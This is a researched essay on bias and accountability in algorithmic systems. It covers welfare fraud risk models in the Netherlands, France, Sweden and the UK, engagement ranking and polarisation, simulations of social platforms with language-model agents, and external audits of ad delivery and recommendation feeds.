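The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which applications staff should check, and one input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that using nationality this way was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. A parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, concluded that the treatment of parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The tax authority also kept a separate list of suspected fraudsters, which van Schie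 and colleagues say included notes on people's "non-western appearance" and donations to mosques.

The risk model helps explain who came under suspicion, but not why the consequences were so severe. Officials often demanded that parents repay all the benefit they had received because of a minor error. Removing nationality from the model would have spread this treatment more evenly without making it less harsh.

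### Rotterdam's 315 variables

Rotterdam hired the consulting firm Accenture to build a model that ranked people on welfare by their risk of fraud. The city used it from about 2018 to 2021 and investigated roughly the top 10%. The model learned from known fraud cases, so it could reproduce any bias in how officials had chosen whom to investigate.

It used 315 variables. The table shows some of them, with their importance on a scale where age, the most important, is 100.

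| Input | Relative importance | Removed in 2021? |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 100.00 | No |
| Days since the city imposed a language requirement | 15.15 | Yes |
| Length of current relationship | 12.44 | No |
| Mother's age at first childbirth | 11.17 | No |
| Number of children | 10.85 | No |
| Being a woman | 9.90 | Yes |
| Spoken Dutch | 3.84 | Yes |

Other inputs recorded caseworkers' opinions, such as how well a person coped with pressure. Very few concerned the claim itself, for example how much money someone received or whether they qualified for it.

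Van Schie and colleagues argue that officials could have recognised the bias from the list of inputs before using the model. The list gave them good reason to investigate, but an input's importance shows only how much the model relies on it, not whether it raises or lowers the score. To find out who scored high, Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and tested it on realistic profiles. Non-Dutch mothers with money problems were among the types the model scored as highest risk, especially if they were young and spoke little Dutch.

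Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never used code to check whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Internal audit documents suggested that the model was hardly better than random selection at finding fraud, so the city could not easily justify the unequal burden by pointing to the model's accuracy. Rotterdam gave up scoring claimants by algorithm in 2023, after the Lighthouse Reports investigation and one by the city itself.

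### How Amsterdam designed Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. It wanted to avoid the failures of earlier Dutch systems, including one it had used itself, which counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. Smart Check assessed new welfare applications, taking over the first screening from caseworkers. The city hoped to investigate fewer applicants and find problems in a larger share of those it investigated. It projected annual savings of €2.4 million and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

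The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, income, housing situation, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

Smart Check used an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that learns a separate curve for each input. One curve might show, for instance, how risk changes with an applicant's savings. The model adds up the values from the curves to produce the score, so staff can see how much each input contributed. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

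Flagged applications were not automatically rejected. According to the city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

Explainability could not solve a problem with the model's training data. The data covered about 3,400 past investigations, and officials had labelled over half of them "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of claimants. The city also admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

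### The first bias test and the correction

The city tested the model on real applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants, to find out which flags were wrong. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
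| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of applicants not worth investigating who were wrongly flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. The third measure, the false positive rate, is more relevant to applicants who had given the city no reason to investigate. Among them, non-Dutch applicants faced a 70% higher risk of being flagged than Dutch ones. The city's measure made the gap look smaller because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants had given no reason to investigate, about 40% compared with 53%. By the fourth measure, Dutch applicants were at a disadvantage.

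The model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Overall, the original model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers.

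To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases labelled worth investigating, they gave more weight to those of Western applicants and less to those of non-Western applicants, and they did the reverse for the other cases. This weakened the association between the label and traits that were more common among non-Western applicants. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

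The correction targeted only nationality. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap widened. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong also grew.

Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the case in calling such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed when groups differ in how often they warrant investigation. Improving one measure does not have to make all the others worse. For example, flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants could have narrowed the first three gaps in the table at once.

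### Objections before the pilot

The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's own data protection officer were among those who approved the project. The Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients, objected to it and persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and exclude age. In March 2022 the Council still called for an end to the experiment, arguing that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

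Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, objected that equal treatment of migrants and non-migrants overall could hide unfairness to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Checking ever smaller groups would not fully solve this, because the groups would soon be too small for anyone to detect bias. His more basic objection was that the city should not use data on past behaviour to judge what people would do in future.

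### The live pilot

According to Lighthouse Reports, the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023, this time with real consequences. The pilot ran from April to July according to the Algorithm Register. Smart Check processed nearly 1,600 applications in total.

The model's biases were now reversed. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also increased the number of investigations, which the city had wanted to reduce, and was barely more likely than caseworkers to pick applications that deserved investigation.

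The comparison with caseworkers is less certain than the other results. The Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports says the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the comparison relies on caseworkers' results from another period, when the applicants may have been different.

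Lighthouse Reports thinks too low a cut-off caused the excess of investigations. The model was trained on data in which over half the cases deserved investigation, so it predicted far more such cases than there were. A higher cut-off could easily have fixed this.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The correction may have gone too far, the new applicants may have differed from those in the earlier test, and chance may also have contributed. In a hypothetical pilot covering 800 men and 800 women, a model that wrongly flagged 112 men and 137 women would have wrongly flagged 22% more women than men. Yet the z-score would be only about 1.7, below the usual benchmark of 2. A pilot of this size can therefore establish little about a moderate gap.

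The journalists' analysis also has limits. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them the totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, but the differences did not change the main findings.

### Whether the experiment failed

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on development and €35,000 on Deloitte's contract. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model.

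Critics see Smart Check as evidence that technical work cannot make this kind of system fair. Amsterdam followed nearly all the standard advice. It used an explainable model, tested it for bias, applied a correction and consulted outsiders, but the result was still biased. The city's Algorithm Register entry had said that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive traits and identified applications worth investigating better than staff did, but the pilot supported neither claim.

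Others can reasonably argue that the testing worked, because officials found a problem on a small scale, published unusually detailed information and stopped before the system became routine. Rotterdam, by contrast, used its model for about three years without a comparable test. But this argument fits the live pilot better than the earlier bias test, which had given officials false confidence. The pilot also put some applicants through real investigations.

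When Amsterdam ended its Smart Check pilot, it went back to caseworkers whose own decisions were biased against women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, found this part of the decision difficult. The Pulitzer Center reported that the city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. The strongest case for ending the pilot, which holds even if the caseworkers were biased, is that the model had shown no clear advantage to justify the risk.

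### Sweden and the United Kingdom

In November 2024, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported on a model that Försäkringskassan, Sweden's social insurance agency, had used to check claims by parents caring for sick children. The model disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without a degree.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions has used machine learning to select claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for fraud checks. In December 2024 the Guardian reported that an internal assessment had found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had not yet checked for disparities by race or sex. It said that a person always made the final decision, but this does not prevent unequal investigation if the model chooses which claims are reviewed.

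### France's new model and the court case

CNAF calculates more than 13 million scores a month from data on over 32 million people, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). In October 2024, 15 organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to rule against the system, and ten more have since joined.

CNAF replaced its 2018 model in January 2026 and published the new one's source code. According to CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), the new model is designed to find households that were overpaid by at least €600 over at least six months, whether or not they intended to be. It was trained on 12,000 randomly selected households, 18% of which met this definition. Random selection avoids a major weakness of the Dutch models, which were trained only on people whom officials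 had already chosen to investigate.

The published figures show how much each input raises the odds of a large overpayment. In one version of the model, receiving more than €250 a month in in-work benefit multiplies the odds by 2.7, and having a child over 19 at home multiplies them by 1.5. If a household with neither has a 10% risk, an otherwise identical household receiving that much benefit has a risk of about 23%, and one that also has a child over 19 at home has a risk of about 31%.

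CNAF excluded sex, nationality and address, and the final model has no variable for disability benefits, but it does use income and the receipt of means-tested benefits. CNAF acknowledges that the model therefore targets poorer households more than richer ones, but considers this necessary because most errors occur in means-tested benefits. It adds that the model targets households with low, changing incomes more than those with no income.

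The dispute is therefore mainly about whether a better chance of finding errors justifies putting more of the burden of checks on poor people. In 2024, under the old model, the scores led to 166,000 checks. CNAF classed only 7% of these as fraud, though many of the others may have found honest mistakes.

La Quadrature du Net says the Défenseur des droits, the French ombudsman, confirmed the discrimination in an opinion sent to the court in October 2025, and that CNAF acknowledged discriminatory effects in an internal study. According to a later court filing by La Quadrature du Net (2026), that study covered both the old and the new model. In April 2026 the Défenseur des droits criticised the agencies in *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026) for justifying unequal targeting weakly and evaluating its effects poorly. The plaintiffs had expected a public hearing in spring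 2026 and want the court to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

Agencies could instead choose people at random, which would spread the burden evenly but find fewer errors per check. A working group of CNAF's ethics committee concluded in November 2025 that the agency could hardly avoid a debate about this. Preventing errors would reduce the need for checks of either kind. France now fills in many claimants' income declarations with data from employers and other agencies, and CNAF reported in April 2026 that claimants approve 96% of these without requesting changes.

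## Models of how ranking for engagement could increase polarisation

A social media feed ranks posts by combining many predictions about each one, whereas a fraud model ranks claimants by a single prediction. Critics think the usual way of combining these predictions favours hostile posts. Their argument depends on simple arithmetic and on assumptions about how people react to what they see.

### The engagement formula

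As in X's feed, the usual method is to multiply the predicted probability of each action by a weight and add up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ might be the probability that the viewer likes the post, and w₁ the value the platform places on a like. The table gives an example with invented probabilities, where a like is worth 1 and a reply is worth 10.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
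|---|---|---|---|
| Calm post | 10% | 0.5% | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 |
| Angry post | 6% | 2% | 0.06 + 0.20 = 0.26 |

The angry post ranks higher, although the viewer is less likely to like it. With these probabilities, it ranks higher whenever a reply is worth more than about 2.7 likes. The formula gives furious and grateful replies the same weight.

The ten-to-one ratio is realistic. X added its working weights to its public code on 13 August 2026, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that analyses the code, lists a weight of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply. Platforms often change these weights. In a later release, a like had a weight of 0.708, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by a user called Mick. If the reply weight was still 5, a reply was then worth about seven likes.

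X's negative weights could reverse the order of the two posts. In August the weight for a report was −234, or −468 on a scale where a like is worth 1. If the viewer had a one-in-4,000 chance of reporting the angry post, its score would fall to about 0.14, just below the calm one. The weights apply to predictions about one viewer, not to counts of what other people have done, so the widespread claim that one report cancels 468 likes is wrong. The weights alone therefore cannot show whether X favours angry posts, because that also depends on how often real viewers reply to such posts and how often they report them.

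### From the score to polarisation

Researchers have proposed several ways that ranking by this score could make people more hostile to their opponents. Each relies on a different premise, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

The simplest model is that ranking for engagement shows people more hostile posts. This would increase polarisation if hostile posts attract more of the reactions the ranking formula rewards, and if seeing them makes people colder towards the other side. Stray and colleagues cite several studies, including a field experiment on toxic posts, in which toxic posts and attacks on the other side received more engagement. The evidence from X in Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, is less clear. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but the most hostile or antidemocratic political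 posts drew no more than moderate ones. Piccardi and colleagues think the ranking probably amplifies hostile posts anyway, because it amplifies politics in general. If so, changing the weight the formula gives each reaction might reduce the number of political posts in the feed without making the remaining ones less hostile.

A feed could also reduce contact with the other side through a feedback loop. People engage more with posts that match their politics, so the system shows more of them, which leaves fewer opposing posts to engage with. Suppose a feed starts evenly split, the viewer is 1.5 times as likely to engage with a like-minded post as with an opposing one, and each update divides the space in proportion to engagement. The ratio of like-minded to opposing posts grows by half each time, so after five updates 88% of the feed is like-minded, and the share keeps rising towards 100%.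 As with predictive policing, a small change in design stops the runaway effect. If the platform always filled a fifth of the feed equally from both sides, the like-minded share would settle at about 76%.

This loop requires that people engage more with their own side and that losing contact with the other side makes them more hostile. Neither is certain. Someone who enjoys arguing with opponents will reply to them often, so a formula that rewards replies will show her more posts from the other side. Contact with the other side may also do little to reduce hostility. Piccardi and colleagues note that field experiments that changed feeds, for example by adding posts from the other party, have found both decreases and increases in polarisation.

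A viewer who sees many posts from her political opponents may still get a distorted picture of them. The sociologist Chris Bail calls this distortion the "social media prism". Suppose members of the other party write 90 calm posts and ten angry ones, with the scores in the table above. If her feed has room for 20 of them, it will show all ten angry posts and ten calm ones. Half of what she sees from the other party will be angry, compared with a tenth of what its members wrote. To confirm this explanation, researchers would have to show that ranked feeds overrepresent extreme opponents, that viewers take these people as typical, and that this mistake makes viewers dislike the other side more.

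The score may also affect what people write. Authors who notice that angry posts reach more readers could learn to write more of them, and then even people who use a chronological feed would see more angry posts. If authors do change their tone in response to engagement, the change would have to show up in the same authors' posts over time. Experiments like that of Stray and colleagues can hardly test this, because the participants provide only a tiny part of the reactions most authors get. X seems to take authors' incentives seriously. According to Mick, it now labels posts that push people to reply, and its code describes removing the points those posts would get for predicted replies, though Mick could not confirm that this was already in effect.

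Finally, ranking may change whom people follow. Users who discover a partisan commentator through a ranked feed may follow him, and they will still see his posts if they later switch to a chronological feed. An experiment that turned off ranking for existing users could then find no effect on hostility, even if ranking had increased it years earlier. Testing this requires records of how people found the accounts they follow. For this explanation to hold, the accounts people found through ranking would have to be more partisan than those they found in other ways, and people would have to keep following them.

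### Simulated platforms

Researchers cannot rerun the history of Facebook or X without ranking, so some build artificial platforms. In an agent-based model, a computer simulates many individuals who follow set rules and respond to one another. The best-known example is Thomas Schelling's model from the early 1970s, in which households that preferred neighbours like themselves ended up in segregated areas. A model can reproduce a pattern and still leave out one of its real causes. Redlining, for example, contributed to segregation in American cities, but Schelling's model produced segregation without it.

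Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, used a language model instead of simple rules to simulate users' decisions. They created 500 agents with personas based on respondents to a US election survey, including age, income, religion and party. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen agent could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow another agent. GPT-4o-mini made these decisions based on the agent's persona.

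The agents sorted themselves by party. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with the E–I index, the number of links between groups minus the number within them, divided by the total. It averaged −0.84, meaning about 92% of follow links stayed within a group. The most popular tenth of agents had 75–80% of all followers. More partisan agents had slightly more followers, but the correlation was 0.11, so partisanship explained about 1% of the variation in follower numbers.

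Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms. Their basic platform does not quite show this, because it used a simple form of engagement-based ranking. Half of each agent's timeline consisted of popular posts from accounts the agent did not follow, chosen according to how often others had reposted them. A version that showed the newest posts from those accounts instead provides better evidence. Agents still followed mostly their own side, so the partisan clusters did not depend on ranking by engagement, at least in this simulation.

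The chronological version spread attention more evenly. The most popular agent had an average of 56 followers, down from 203. But the link between partisanship and influence became stronger, perhaps because extreme posts stood out more in an unfiltered feed.

Larooij and Törnberg also tested five other changes:

- Showing more posts from the other party had little effect, because agents still engaged mostly with their own side.
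- Favouring posts that showed empathy and reasoning weakened the link between partisanship and influence. It also reduced the share of links within groups from about 92% to 87%, but concentrated attention on fewer posts.
- Favouring less popular posts spread attention more evenly but did not reduce partisan sorting.
- Hiding follower and repost counts changed little.
- Hiding agents' biographies from potential followers also changed little.

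They made these changes more extreme than a real company would accept and treated the results as upper limits on what such changes could achieve. That is reasonable only if people would respond to the changes as the agents did. The simulation measured who followed whom, not how the agents felt about the other party, so the result is more about echo chambers than affective polarisation.

### Whether simulated users behave like people

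The same two researchers have written one of the sharpest criticisms of this method. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 studies that simulated social behaviour with language-model agents. Fifteen had checked their agents only by subjective means, such as asking people, or even another language model, whether the behaviour seemed believable. Most relied on a single run of the simulation, although chance can change the result. (*Can We Fix Social Media?* used five runs and repeated the basic simulation with two other language models.)

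More rigorous checks often examined the wrong thing, such as whether agents' posts resembled real ones. A test of ranking depends on whether agents like, repost and follow as real users would. Language models also tend to exaggerate stereotypes when they play members of a group. A model told to be a Republican may avoid Democrats more consistently than most Republicans do, which would make the simulated network look more divided than a human one.

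Apparently spontaneous division in these simulations may also partly repeat published findings, because the language models' training data include research on echo chambers, as Larooij and Törnberg (2025) point out in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*.

Results can also depend heavily on details of a model's set-up. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, simulated 100 agents with fixed opinions on whether governments should regulate advanced AI. When the starting network linked slightly more agents who agreed, the share of interactions between like-minded agents rose from 46% to 54%. A researcher who tried only one of these networks could have reported either mostly mixed contact or an echo chamber, depending on which one they used. Real networks also differ in this way,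 so the sensitivity is not necessarily a flaw, but it limits how far conclusions can be generalised.

Sensitivity to the wording of a prompt is harder to excuse. In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues had agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Rewriting the same persona as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph cut cooperation by 76 percentage points in GPT-5.2 and changed it by about one point in DeepSeek-V3.2. No study has shown that simulated feeds are this sensitive to wording, but few have checked.

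A better test is to compare a simulated change with a real experiment. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) added news posts to the feeds of simulated users and compared the results with an earlier study of people. Attention to news rose in both studies, by a similar amount relative to the news added. This is encouraging, but the outcome was engagement with news, not hostility, and the two studies measured attention differently.

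The comparison also did not cover the largest effect, which came from placing news near the top of the feed. Adding two news posts at random positions raised news from 1.1% to 7.6% of the agents' actions, while putting two near the top raised it to 40.8%. People pay more attention to the top of a feed partly because they stop scrolling. The agents received all 40 posts at once, so their preference for the top may be due more to how a language model processes a long prompt.

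### The sceptical case

Even if some of these mechanisms work, sceptics doubt that ranking explains much of the hostility, partly because many people want partisan content. US talk radio and cable news attracted large partisan audiences without personalised feeds, and a user who enjoys attacks on the other party can easily follow people who post them. The effect of ranking should be judged against what she would otherwise read or watch, which may be just as hostile. Partisan clusters also formed under the chronological feed in Larooij and Törnberg's model, which supports the sceptics' view only as far as the model's agents resemble people.

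Feed ranking cannot have started the rise in affective polarisation in the United States, though it may have added to it. Polarisation was already growing before Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006, and Twitter did not begin ranking its main timeline by predicted interest until 2016.

Most of what people see in their feeds is not political. Li and colleagues cite a 2022 Pew finding that about 8% of the tweets in users' timelines were political. The share was 32% in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, but they excluded people who saw little politics and ran the experiment during the 2024 election campaign. Their participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, and about a third of the political posts were hostile or antidemocratic by the study's definition. If only 8% of the posts had been political, and the same proportion of those had been hostile or antidemocratic, the average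 participant would have seen about four hostile or antidemocratic posts a day.

However, a minority of users can have much more hostile feeds than the average. Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts further down users' feeds, an average of 85 per user per day but only 22 for the median user. Ranking could therefore have little effect on most people and a large effect on those who see the most politics. If these people also write many of the political posts that others read, their hostility could spread well beyond their own feeds.

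## Test adverts, automated accounts and viewing records

Outside researchers can measure what a real platform recommends, which simulated users cannot show. Without changing anyone's feed, they can buy adverts and see who gets them, run their own accounts, or collect records of what people watched and read. Test adverts have produced the clearest evidence of discrimination, because platforms give advertisers some information about who saw each one.

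### How an advert finds its audience

An advertiser on Facebook chooses who may see an advert, and the platform decides which of them do. Whenever a user's feed has room for an advert, Facebook runs an auction among the adverts aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for each advert's score:

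total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will take the action the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Suppose an employer bids $1 per click for a job advert, and Facebook predicts a 3% chance that a certain man will click and a 2% chance that a certain woman will. Ignoring advert quality, the advert is worth 3 cents for him and 2 cents for her. If the best rival advert in the auction is worth 2.5 cents for both, he sees the job advert and she does not, even though their predicted chances of clicking differ by only one percentage point.

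Competition between advertisers can skew who sees an advert even if men and women are equally interested in it. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) describes a test by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker in which an advert for careers in science and technology, intended equally for both sexes, reached more men because women were more expensive to reach.

### Paired adverts

To isolate the platform's effect on who sees an advert, researchers run several adverts at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. Who is online and how much other advertisers bid then affect all the adverts alike, so neither can explain why one reaches more men than another.

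Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, used this method on Facebook. They advertised 11 kinds of job, with five pictures for each. Facebook reports the sex of an advert's viewers but not their race, so the researchers used public voter records to build audiences in which a viewer's location indicated race.

Researchers ran adverts for three types of job and requested the same audience for each. The adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female, and the audience for taxi jobs was 75% Black. The researchers caution that other adverts for the same jobs might reach different people.

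The skew did not depend on users' reactions to the adverts. Ali and colleagues made some pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank square but software could still read the image. When any US user could receive the adverts, the audience was about 58% men for stereotypically masculine pictures and 44% for feminine ones, whether the pictures were visible or transparent. Facebook's software had evidently classified the pictures and predicted who would like them. Budget also affected who saw the adverts, as the same advert's audience was over 55% men with a very low budget and under 45% with a high one.

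Facebook could reply that lumber and cashier jobs need different people, and US law lets employers advertise according to genuine qualifications. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, tested this defence by pairing similar jobs at companies that employed different proportions of men and women. One pair was delivery drivers at Domino's, where 98% were men, and at Instacart, where more than half were women. The other pairs were software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller.

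On Facebook, all nine comparisons (three pairs of jobs, each tested on three audiences) showed a significant skew in the same direction as the existing workforce. A higher share of women saw the Instacart advert than the Domino's one, though the work was much the same. The gap narrowed but did not disappear when the researchers asked Facebook to show the adverts to as many people as possible instead of seeking applications.

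Only one of the nine comparisons on LinkedIn was significant, and only just, so LinkedIn probably had no skew as large as Facebook's. But the samples were too small to rule out a slight one. In one trial, among viewers whose sex the researchers could infer, women made up 49% of those who saw the Domino's advert and 54% of those who saw the Instacart advert. With about 450 such viewers per advert, the gap would have been significant only if it exceeded roughly 6.5 percentage points.

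European tests gave similar results. In the United Kingdom, the campaign group Global Witness found that women made up 95% of the people Facebook showed an advert for nursery nurses, and men made up 75% of those it showed an advert for pilots. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's delivery of job adverts reinforced gender stereotypes and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted it, Dotto reported for CNN. According to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira, the institute accepted Global Witness's research as enough to presume indirect discrimination. France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion in October 2025, which Meta disputes, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

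### Meta's settlement over housing adverts

The US government sued Meta over housing adverts in June 2022 and settled within a week. According to the US Department of Justice's summary, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. It also stopped offering housing advertisers a tool that found users similar to their existing customers, and it agreed to build a "Variance Reduction System".

The system compares the people who could have seen an advert with those who did. For each group, it takes the share of impressions (single showings of an advert) that a representative delivery would produce and subtracts the actual share. The variance is half the sum of these differences, ignoring their signs:

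variance = ½ Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

If men and women should each receive half the impressions, but men receive 62%, the variance is ½(0.12 + 0.12), or 12%. To remove it, Meta would have to move 12% of the impressions from men to women. Meta knows users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race from surnames and postcodes.

When the variance is too high, the system adjusts the advertiser's bids. In the earlier auction, multiplying the job advert's bid for the woman by 1.3 would raise its value from 2 cents to 2.6 cents, enough to beat the rival. The adjustment uses a numerical summary of the viewer instead of a direct record of race or sex.

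The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* says that, by the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the variance to 10% or less for 91.7% of housing adverts by sex and 81.0% by estimated race. The agreement put Meta under court oversight until 27 June 2026. A consulting firm, Guidehouse, checks Meta's figures using data that Meta supplies, and runs no test adverts.

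Imana, Shen and colleagues ran the first fully independent test of the system. They bought pairs of identical adverts and labelled one of each pair as housing, which switches the system on. The variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 comparisons without the system, but with it was below 10% in every case and below 5% in 15. The system had less to correct by sex, because the variance without it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons.

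These results slightly overstate how well the system works. Outsiders cannot see Meta's eligible shares, so the researchers estimated them by averaging the delivery of the corrected adverts, and those adverts will naturally be close to their own average. But some of the change is visible without this estimate. An advert for a hair product reached an audience that was 60–65% Black without the system and 43–44% Black with it.

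Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, where it seems to have much less effect. When the researchers labelled the same hair advert as a job or credit advert, Black users still made up 55–60% of its audience. They tested only one advert in this part of the study, but repeated the test on three audiences.

Across the 36 pairs, adverts with the correction system reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12%. In four of six comparisons for the hair advert, both groups saw it less, so the system partly achieved equality by showing the advert to fewer people.

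The settlement's terms allow this because they count impressions, not people. An advert shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have no variance by sex. The terms also count every advert above a minimum size equally, so Meta could meet its target for race while leaving the largest 19% uncorrected. In a sample of US political adverts, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. Imana and colleagues show that the terms permit this gap, but not that Meta exploits it.

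### Dividing the budget

Advertisers can try a simpler correction by running separate campaigns for men and women and splitting the budget between them. In tests by Imana and colleagues, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at lower cost. However, platforms forbid US advertisers to target housing, job or credit adverts by sex, so only the platforms could split the budget for those adverts.

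Corpus and Koenecke tried the method with a state agency that wanted its Google Search adverts for small-business help to reach men and women equally. Over 31 weeks, a campaign designed to get the most clicks delivered 55.0% of its impressions to men, among users whose sex Google had inferred. A campaign designed to get people to use the website delivered 48.6% to men. Men were more likely than women to click, which may explain the first result. An advertiser's choice of goal can therefore introduce an unintended skew.

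Separate campaigns for men and women reduced men's share of impressions to 52.2%. The share stayed above 50% because showing adverts to women cost more, so equal budgets bought fewer impressions among women. The separate campaigns also excluded everyone whose sex Google could not guess, a group that may more often be poor or non-binary. Corpus and Koenecke therefore tested a version that included these users, which they call a useful middle ground. It cost less than strict separation, but men still received 54.7% of impressions, and the uncertainty was large enough that the true improvement could be zero.

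### Political adverts

The same delivery system also affects which parties voters hear from. In *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media*, Bär, Corso and colleagues (2026) studied more than 110,000 adverts that parties and candidates ran on Facebook and Instagram before the 2024 European Parliament elections. They looked at adverts that did not target either sex.

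After adjustment for country, age targeting, content and competition, the gap between men's and women's shares of the audience was 6.2 percentage points larger for populist parties. An audience that would otherwise be 50% men would be about 53% men, because each point added to men's share comes off women's. Before these adjustments, the differences in some countries were much bigger. In Sweden, men made up 71% of the audience for far-right parties' adverts and 44% for far-left parties'.

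This study observed real campaigns rather than testing matched adverts, so it is weaker evidence about the algorithm than the job tests. Populist parties' voters are disproportionately male, and men may simply have engaged more with these parties' adverts. Bär and colleagues say the pattern "may reflect" algorithmic bias. Whatever the cause, parties that try to address everyone can end up reaching different electorates.

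### Automated accounts

Outside researchers get no advertiser's report for ordinary posts and videos, so many create accounts run by scripts, often called sock puppets. Each account first watches or follows partisan material to signal a political leaning to the platform, and the script then records what the platform recommends. Because researchers control everything the accounts do, they can compare accounts that differ only in their politics.

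In a 2023 audit of YouTube, Muhammad Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 automated accounts. Partisan accounts received recommendations that matched their politics, and for right-leaning accounts the match grew closer as they followed successive recommendations. The videos did not become meaningfully more extreme. Recommendations from channels the researchers classed as problematic, such as those promoting conspiracy theories, became more common but never exceeded 2.5% of the total. Over a third of the accounts encountered at least one such recommendation.

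Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues audited TikTok during the 2024 US presidential campaign, running automated accounts 323 times over 27 weeks in New York, Texas and Georgia. Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.8% more material matching their politics than accounts trained on Democratic ones. The Democratic accounts saw about 7.5% more material from the opposing party than the Republican accounts did. Differences in the videos' popularity did not explain the imbalance, which came mostly from videos attacking the opposing party.

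On X, Jinyi Ye, Luca Luceri and Emilio Ferrara ran 120 accounts before the same election. Left-leaning and right-leaning accounts were both shown more posts from their own side, and new accounts with no political history got a right-leaning feed. Before Germany's election in February 2025, Global Witness found a similar lean to the right using a handful of new accounts that followed the four largest parties. Of the party-political posts recommended from accounts they did not follow, 78% on TikTok and 64% on X supported the far-right AfD, which won about a fifth of the vote. These percentages are rough because the test used so few accounts.

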